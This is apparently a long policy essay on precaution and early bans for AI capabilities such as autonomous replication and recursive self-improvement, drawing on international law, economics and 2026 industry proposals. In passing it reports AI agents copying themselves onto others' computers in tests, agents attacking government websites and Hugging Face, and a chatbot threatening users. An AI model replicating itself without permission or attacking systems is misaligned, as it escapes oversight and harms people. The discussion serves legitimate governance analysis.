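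The tribunal's seabed chamber went further in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). A company needs a state sponsor to explore for minerals under the high seas, and the chamber advised on the sponsor's duties. Mining regulations had already made Principle 15 binding on sponsors. The chamber added that precaution is part of their general duty of due diligence, which requires them to make the best possible effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. A sponsor breaches this duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Riskier activities require more care, and care that was once adequate may become inadequate as knowledge grows.

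The chamber also saw a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. A commentary published by the American Society of International Law called this perhaps the most significant part of the opinion. But the trend has not yet made precaution a customary rule, and the United States has long insisted that it is only an "approach".

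The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 moved in the same direction, but the judges treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and said that the principles in the climate treaties are not "standalone obligations". They did agree with the seabed chamber that a state fails in its duty to prevent environmental harm if it disregards plausible risks. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, summarises the result as a duty to do the utmost to limit climate change, including by acting on fossil fuel production.

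The judges also held that due diligence requires states to seek out the scientific information they need. This may be the most useful part of the opinion for AI, because a government with a duty to investigate could not rely solely on industry's research, as regulators did with leaded petrol, or treat its own ignorance as a reason to wait.

### Treaties that turned caution into restraint

Governments have gone much further when they have written the restraint into a treaty. The 1972 convention on dumping at sea listed the substances that ships could not dump. Under a 1996 protocol, ships may instead dump only a few kinds of material, such as dredged mud, and only with a permit. In 2006, the parties added carbon dioxide to the permitted materials so that companies could store it under the seabed.

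A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic did reverse the burden of proof. It banned dumping radioactive waste but let Britain and France keep the option of resuming if they reported studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or sea life. They gave up the option in 1998. Both dumping treaties followed decades of dumping, so neither was a pre-emptive ban.

The best precedent for AI is an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which nine countries and the European Union signed in 2018. Ice covered the area for most of the year, so nobody had fished there commercially, and nobody knew what fish it contained. The parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, agreed to keep their commercial fleets out for 16 years from 2021 while scientists study the ecosystem. The ban then renews every five years unless a party objects.

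The agreement shows that rival powers can give up an activity before it begins because they don't know enough about it. It also has most of the features that critics of AI red lines could ask for, including an end date and a research programme. But the parties gave up very little, since the value of the fish was unknown and ice kept most boats away. The agreement is therefore consistent with the idea that governments readily ban activities they have little interest in.

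Geoengineering, large-scale intervention to cool the climate, is a harder test because some people want it. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering projects that might affect biodiversity without an adequate scientific basis. They exempted small studies in controlled settings, and a replication ban would need the same exemption for research like Palisade's. Their decision was not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. In 2012, a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada to make plankton grow. The following year, the parties to the dumping protocol agreed on a binding rule against such projects, but it has not taken effect because too few of them have ratified it.

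Courts have also upheld precautionary restrictions. In 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the closure of deep-sea areas to fishing gear that touches the seabed, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Scientists had already identified vulnerable habitats there, so the court did not have to decide how far a restriction can rest on conjecture.

### Does the principle reach AI?

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration concerns measures to prevent "environmental degradation", which does not include an AI system copying itself onto other people's computers. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law covers only the environment.

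Druzin and colleagues reply that governments have already extended precaution to food, chemicals and biotechnology, and that EU courts apply it to health and consumer safety in general. They add that environmental law was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

The examples are more persuasive than the argument from purpose. Nearly every law protects people, so a shared purpose cannot show that one field's rules apply in another. Governments have extended precaution to other fields, but usually by writing it into a particular treaty, as they did with the food safety agreement. This suggests they would have to do the same for AI.

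Due diligence is a more promising route, because it has roots outside environmental law. In 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships off its coast. The judges reasoned that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires similar care from states that allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents.

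There are two legal obstacles. First, states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and the Partnership on AI's staff point out that AI agents may behave unpredictably. Second, the UN's legal experts limited their 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm to activities with physical consequences, so they may not cover purely digital damage.

The first obstacle has become smaller. In 2024, a government could have called autonomous replication a guess, but the tests of 2026 are surely "plausible indications" of a risk. Researchers have also found that an American company's agents attacked Australian government websites, so the American government can hardly claim that harm abroad from AI agents is unforeseeable. The indications of a risk from runaway self-improvement are still mostly forecasts and the developers' own warnings.

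Even if a duty of due diligence covers AI, it would not necessarily require a ban. The duty requires a state to make a proper effort but lets the state choose the means, such as testing, licensing or security rules. The ICJ said that states must cooperate in good faith on climate change but "are not required to conclude treaties", and the law on AI is far less developed.

Druzin and colleagues also rely on the right to life. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must protect people from dangerous AI whoever builds it. Campaigners could then take complaints to human rights courts and committees, whereas few tribunals could rule on a general duty of precaution. A complainant would still have to persuade judges that the danger was real enough to trigger the state's duty to protect.

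The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The duty covers only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party could carry out the assessment and comply without banning anything.

Lawyers took up the subject more urgently after the incidents of summer 2026. Harold Hongju Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, and Beatrice Walton both teach law at Yale. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), they argue that technology leaders' warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Their argument implies that existing law is not enough.

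In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. If they are right, limits will be easier to defend as cost-effective, since a limit that nobody can check offers little protection. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) examines whether international law is a suitable tool for governing AI at all.

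### Does strong precaution forbid the ban too?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that its strong version is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every option carries some risk. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until somebody proves it safe, it protects patients from side effects but may let others die for lack of treatment. A rule against any unproven risk would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others.

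Winter and Bullock similarly think that a "hard" precautionary principle would stop the development of transformative AI for the foreseeable future, although such AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They object less to the EU's version, which weighs the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses that version.

Sunstein's position helps critics of red lines less than they tend to suppose. As Druzin and colleagues point out, he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he wants regulators to secure a large margin of safety in the cheapest way, which is close to Principle 15.

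In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by limiting when it applies. He used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following that rule in daily life would make people absurdly timid, so Gardiner restricted it to cases that meet three conditions borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. He also required the outcomes to be realistic, which excludes merely imagined threats.

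The conditions fit autonomous replication fairly well. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a disastrous escape, the tests have shown that an escape is a realistic possibility, and hardly anyone needs AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The conditions fit recursive self-improvement badly, because the companies and governments pursuing it care a great deal about the possible gains. Sunstein objected that Gardiner's principle risks being trivial, since anyone would remove a danger of catastrophe if doing so required almost no sacrifice. The objection is fair, but it gives opponents of a replication ban little support, because a principle can justify a ban even if it is trivial.

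Daniel Steel, another philosopher, offered a more general answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires consistency: a version of the principle used to support a measure must not also count against it. Anyone who proposes a ban has to state how much evidence of harm is enough and apply the same standard to the harm the ban might do. If several measures pass, Steel prefers the one with the lowest costs and mildest side effects.

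If the standard is that researchers have demonstrated how the harm could occur, a replication ban meets it because of the 2026 tests. But nobody has shown how a narrow ban that permits research could lead to a disaster.

A complete ban on recursive self-improvement is harder to justify on precautionary grounds. Nobody has observed a runaway process, so the ban's supporters need a lower standard of evidence, such as a plausible account of how the harm might happen. But critics can then offer plausible accounts of harm from the ban, such as a secret programme in a country that ignores it, or a medical discovery that comes too late. Both sides' fears meet the lower standard, which again leads to the paralysis that Sunstein described. Mandatory checks on automated research avoid much of this problem because they let the research continue.

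### A reason to act, but not a choice of measure

The precautionary approach is most useful against a critic whose only argument is that the harm is unproven. Governments have accepted in many treaties that lack of proof alone does not justify doing nothing about a grave environmental threat. Their reasoning also applies to other grave threats, although the law they made covers only environmental ones. A critic who thinks AI should be treated differently has to explain why, for example by showing that governments could still act in time once the harm was proven.

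But the principle gives a government little guidance on what to do once it accepts that it should act. In the cases and treaties, precaution led to an exchange of information about a nuclear plant, to a catch limit for tuna and to a ban on Arctic fishing. Each could be a reasonable response to an uncertain threat, depending on how bad the harm might be and what people would lose under the restriction.

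A narrow ban on autonomous replication is defensible because it would sacrifice so little. For recursive self-improvement, precaution supports an immediate duty to investigate and report, but anyone who wants a complete halt also has to show that the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected harm from halting.

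## When does acting early beat waiting for evidence?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting, mostly using forests and pollution as examples. Their central idea is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Critics of early AI bans use it to argue for waiting, but it can also support a ban if waiting too long would be harder to undo than banning too early.

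### Harm can be irreversible, and so can a ban

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities whose environmental costs nobody can predict. They concluded that in certain important cases, an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, gave the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often.

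Suppose a road is worth 20, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either nothing or 30, with equal chances. The forest is worth 15 on average, so a planner who uses averages builds the road and gets 20. A planner who waits to find out builds only if the forest is worthless, and gets either 20 or 30, an average of 25. Waiting is better unless the delay itself loses more than 5. That difference of 5 is the option value, and it exists only if the planner learns something while waiting.

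Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that the cost of protection can be irreversible too. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back. The two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions", because irreversible damage is a reason to act early and irreversible spending is a reason to wait. With AI, an escaped replicator that nobody can recall is like the lost forest, and a needless ban that governments never repeal is like the filters.

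Neither effect is always stronger. Pindyck reviewed models of climate policy and found that those without catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly. Models with catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter limits, but only if the chance of catastrophe depended strongly on the amount of pollution. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

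### The critics' use of option value

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, applied the idea to AI in comments to the White House science office in autumn 2025. It recommended "strategic forbearance", meaning that regulators enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they gather evidence. It argues that waiting lets regulators write more precise rules later, and that acting now imposes "irreversible regulatory costs".

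ICLE cites Arrow and Fisher, who used irreversibility to justify restricting an activity. ICLE instead treats the regulation itself as the irreversible act. That is a fair use of the theory, since governments often struggle to repeal rules, but it leaves out the irreversible harm that could occur without regulation. It also fits awkwardly with ICLE's request that every new AI rule have an expiry date or a periodic review, because a rule that officials can easily drop destroys much less option value.

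ICLE's main precedent is private spaceflight. In 2004, Congress stopped the aviation regulator from setting rules to protect people on board unless a serious incident occurred. Operators still needed licences and had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. ICLE credits this restraint with helping to create a thriving industry.

Spaceflight is unusually well suited to waiting for evidence. A crash would mostly hurt people who had accepted the risk, and everyone would know about it at once, so officials could write the missing rule before many more people died. A self-replicating AI, by contrast, could spread unnoticed on the computers of people who had never agreed to the risk. The spaceflight precedent also shows that a decision to wait can become entrenched. Congress meant the restriction to end in 2012, but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

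### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. The paper was responding to a broad group that included Governor Newsom and 17 academics. Newsom said when he vetoed California's AI safety bill that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The academics wrote in 2024 that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

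Casper and his co-authors argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure. A clean record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. Five of the 17 academics had company ties that their article did not disclose.

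Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it proves less than it seems to because they chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. The early fears about recombinant DNA, by contrast, mostly faded after a few years of experiments.

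Their most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents and document how they would shut a system down. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because they produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that carefully tailored policy can speed up scientific understanding.

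But Casper and his co-authors concede that limited understanding can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules. A ban on autonomous replication is a substantive rule, so their argument alone does not justify one. Like the 17 academics, they want stronger evidence for rules that commit a government more heavily, so the two sides are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests. Whether to adopt a particular ban early then depends on how heavily it would commit a government, compared with the risk of waiting.

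### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how these considerations combine. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real risk.

A government can ban a capability now and review the ban later, or it can wait for evidence. If the capability is harmful, the early ban helps only when the harm would arrive before the law could respond, since otherwise a government that waited could still act in time. If the capability is harmless, the ban costs people its benefits until the review, and afterwards too if the review fails to lift it. The government should therefore ban early if

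*q·s·e·H* > (1 − *q*)·[*c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*)·*c*<sub>2</sub>].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the capability is harmful | 0.1 |
| *s* | Chance that the harm comes before the law can respond | 0.5 |
| *e* | Share of the harm that the ban prevents | 0.6 |
| *H* | Size of the harm | 1,000 |
| *c*<sub>1</sub> | Benefits lost before the review | 5 |
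| *c*<sub>2</sub> | Benefits lost after the review if the ban stays | 50 |
| *r* | Chance that the review lifts a needless ban | 0.9 or 0.2 |

The left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. If the review reliably lifts needless bans (*r* = 0.9), the right side is 0.9 × (5 + 0.1 × 50) = 9, and the government should ban early. If the review rarely lifts them (*r* = 0.2), the right side is 0.9 × (5 + 0.8 × 50) = 40.5, and the government should wait. Banning early is better when *r* is above about 0.43.

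Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the ban, because only one of them trusts governments to repeal it. The whaling pause is a reason to doubt that they would. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, lists "political inflexibility" among the reasons environmental policy is hard to reverse, and notes that this kind of irreversibility often has a larger effect than irreversible damage.

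The next table changes other numbers and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable review (*r* = 0.9) | 30 | 9 | Ban early |
| Reliable review, but the law usually responds in time (*s* = 0.1) | 6 | 9 | Wait |
| Reliable review, but people already depend on the capability (*c*<sub>1</sub> = 40) | 30 | 40.5 | Wait |
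| No chance of repeal, but few legitimate uses (*r* = 0, *c*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *c*<sub>2</sub> = 10) | 30 | 9.9 | Ban early |

The second row shows that the case for waiting depends heavily on the law responding in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it will, since evidence about new risks is often slow to emerge and governance can be slow to adapt.

The third row shows what changes once a capability arrives. For a capability that nobody has, *c*<sub>1</sub> is close to zero, because no one uses it or earns money from it. A critic who says the capability does not exist therefore also concedes that a ban would do little harm at first. The value is still above zero, because a ban can stop research that leads to the capability, and a badly worded one can prohibit existing products.

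A narrowly worded ban on autonomous replication looks most like the last row, because its downsides would be so small that it could be worth adopting even if no review ever lifted it. Recursive self-improvement looks more like the third row, because at least one leading company already relies on AI to write most of its code. A ban on self-improvement would be justified only if the expected harm were much larger, and it would need a review that people can trust.

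The model also shows why hindsight is a poor test of an early ban. In *Technology Speed Limits*, published in June, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) say that a famous 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The call may have been premature, but with *q* at 0.1, nine out of ten early bans would turn out unnecessary even if every one was a good bet.

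### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows *q*. Casper and his co-authors quote Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" about artificial general intelligence. But the model can be used without an exact figure. In the original example, an early ban is better if *q* is above about 3% with the reliable review, or above 13% with the unreliable one. People who cannot agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above 3%. If their guesses range from 1% to 20%, they can't use the model to decide whether an early ban is better.

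The model also breaks down when *H* is enormous. If *H* is a million instead of a thousand, a ban with a reliable review is the better choice under the model even when the chance of harm is only about 1 in 30,000. Evidence then hardly matters, and a critic can reply by imagining an equally large disaster that the banned technology would have prevented.

Reviews can also lift a ban that people still need. A clause that makes a ban lapse unless governments renew it raises *r* but lowers *e*, because some necessary bans will lapse.

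Omitting rivals who stay outside the agreement is more serious. They reduce *e*, since they can still cause the harm. If *e* fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the left side would be only 5, and waiting would be better even with the reliable review. Countries that do join may also lose a technological lead, whether or not the capability is dangerous. That loss should be added to the right side. In the example with the reliable review and *e* at 0.6, the early ban is still better only if the loss is below 21.

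*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats competition from rivals as a limit on delay. Its scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer halted, so no stage of development may come more than 12 months late. It also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is the group's judgment too, not a measurement.

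Gan then considers a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and later resumes the original path. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety work. Under one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. The delay itself makes the technology safer, which the simple model leaves out. But if safety research is less productive than that, the plan can't meet both limits.

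Finally, the model assumes that evidence arrives on its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by developing or using it more. Unless it exempts contained tests, a complete ban stops learning by doing, which lowers *r* because the review has less evidence to examine.

For technologies that developers can expand in steps, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit, a cap on growth in each period that regulators raise or hold as they learn. They prove that, within their model, this limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or how much risk it will accept. Limiting growth now preserves the option to stop later. A speed limit suits recursive self-improvement better than a single choice between banning and waiting, but they don't say where to set it or how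 to enforce it.

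## What do critics propose instead of an early ban?

Most critics of early bans want governments to do something else in the meantime. Any alternative requires knowing what governments are waiting for, who would notice it and how quickly officials could then act. The table compares five alternatives on these points.

| Alternative | What would trigger a limit | Who would notice | How long the response would take |
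|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period | The end of a fixed term | Nobody has to | The rest of the term, then the time to pass a law |
| Existing law and liability | Harm to somebody who can sue | The victim or a prosecutor | Usually years |
| Transparency and reporting | Nothing automatic | Developers, then officials and outside researchers | Days or weeks for a report, then the time to pass a law |
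| Radical optionality | Officials' judgement that a risk is intolerable | A well-staffed government agency | Perhaps months if the agency already has the power, otherwise the time to pass a law |
| If-then commitment | A test result named in advance | The developer or an outside evaluator | Very little, if the safeguards are ready |

### A learning period

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (April 2025) asked Congress to temporarily stop federal, state and local governments from making certain new AI rules. Existing laws on deception, civil rights and product recalls would still apply to AI. He wanted to protect small companies and open-source developers, and to give officials time to find out which problems need new rules. American legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared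 with 743 in all of 2024.

A version of the idea reached Congress that summer. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all AI laws for ten years. A later draft cut the period to five, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it even though they share Thierer's distrust of early rules. They point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would probably not have reversed the moratorium or replaced the state laws with federal ones soon.

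The larger problem is that a learning period ends on a set date, whatever happens before then. The spaceflight law that Thierer cites as a precedent let the regulator step in early after a serious incident, but his outline for AI has no such exception. His other precedent, a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes, was temporary at first and became permanent in 2016. Proponents of red lines can also ask how officials would learn anything, since a halt on new rules could block new disclosure requirements. Thierer partly answered this when he told Congress the same year that he was open to federal transparency rules.

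### Existing law and liability

People harmed by an AI system can already sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Winter and Bullock consider this one of the main reasons for companies to avoid harming large numbers of people. But they doubt that current tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, makes companies careful enough.

Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the harm and money can repair it. Both conditions may fail for an escaped replicator. The owner of an infected television box might never notice the copy, the person who released it might be an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model, and a payment would not remove the other copies.

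Campaigners for limits on AI want to keep liability too. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director insists that new oversight must not come with a "liability shield" for the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei on this point and agrees, but adds that liability "cannot do the job on its own". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether liability is enough.

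### Reporting duties and radical optionality

Reporting duties are the easiest alternative for both sides to accept, because they produce the evidence that critics say is missing. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information, from reporting rules, which make them send it to an agency. Transparency rules let outside researchers check a company's claims, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and security details. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist mainly of transparency rules.

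Such duties can require very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California. If a company reported that its model had copied itself onto strangers' servers, the state would have useful evidence, but SB 53 would not give it the power to ban the model.

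Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would hire technical experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and help companies secure their model weights against theft. The strategy is radical mainly in how much it would commit, "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", which Winter and Bullock think is justified because AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They would fund even a measure that had a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

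Winter and Bullock argue that this work must begin before anyone knows whether the danger is real, because hiring people and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. Campaigners make a similar case for early prohibitions. Winter and Bullock also think that detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, but became necessary once development began. By that standard, governments should not wait until a dangerous AI capability is in use to regulate it.

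Winter and Bullock want governments to move from preparation to action once it is clear that regulation is needed, but they do not say which observation would make it clear. They cite the slowness of Congress as an argument against the moratorium, but it is just as much a problem for their own plan, because a strict new rule would need a new law unless an agency already had the power to make it. They chose not to recommend much broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. That is a serious reason, but their plan therefore lacks what might be the fastest response.

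Proponents of a ban can support the preparation without agreeing to wait, as Winter and Bullock themselves point out. They believe an international treaty against developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future, and they ask people who want one to back their measures as well. Experts who can test models would also be useful for enforcing a red line.

### If-then commitments

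An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated capability appears. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could similarly write rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law could bar a developer from publishing a model's weights if the model copies itself onto defended computers in three out of ten tests.

A rule that takes effect only when a capability is observed places little burden on developers before then. It also saves time, because governments will have already negotiated the response. Critics who ask for evidence should prefer it to a learning period, because it depends on an observation rather than an arbitrary date.

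The main reply is that a trigger is inadequate if nobody is bound to obey it. AI companies' safety policies contain if-then commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both already demoted replication as a trigger when Palisade demonstrated it. Competition gives companies a reason to keep weakening such promises. As Fauchet puts it, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone and let its rivals take advantage.

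Outside evaluators can make a promise harder to break only if somebody acts on what they find. Amodei compared the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators can tell the public that Anthropic has missed a trigger, but they can't make the company stop.

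A law could supply the missing penalty, but lawmakers would then be adopting a restriction before the capability existed, which the prematurity objection opposes. A critic who accepts a binding if-then rule therefore no longer objects to legislating early and argues only that the restriction should start later. The delay matters more for some capabilities than others. Developers can use a sealed network to test whether a new model can replicate itself before anyone else gets access, so a restriction triggered by the test result may be early enough. If AI systems were improving themselves very quickly, harm might follow the trigger too soon for the restriction to prevent it.

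### From pausing to pacing

During 2026, several people inside the AI companies began to ask for limits, although few wanted a ban. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The employees were asking for the means to slow down, so their letter is closer to radical optionality than to a red line.

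Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and researchers would have learned little from them. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the prematurity objection, though Amodei believes it no longer applies.

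Amodei no longer wants to wait before slowing down, and he gives two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group could do. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though this forecast may be wrong.

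Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible American law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each leading company, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

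Amodei proposes a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed, and a regulator could extend the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The wait is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI", a research cycle that runs without people.

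Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version, a trial waiting period of 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but considers it far too short. The table gives his group's median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones. These estimates come from the group's own model and are highly uncertain. For the longer waiting period, the group assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

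| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The model predicts that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead from a delay that gives society hardly any extra time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

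Others think the plan goes too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He objected that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while businesses with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

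Lawmakers could answer Sacks by exempting small models, but they would then have to define a small model. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and change.

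The government had done little by early December. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on shared standards "with or without government support". Such standards would start sooner than a law, but companies would still be free to abandon them.

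### A limit measured by prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the most technical proposal. In September, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

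His suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, a tester takes *N* pieces of text and records the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the model gave to each correct piece. The loss and the perplexity are

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. By the formula, the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki argues that major abilities in mathematics and hacking began to appear when the loss fell below 0.8.

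Such a limit would be hard for companies to share because each measures the loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, raised this objection in the company's reply on 4 December, as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Kaplan also warned that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Companies that could not go further in that stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and he thinks this may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o1 had already exposed a weakness in the EU's computing threshold.

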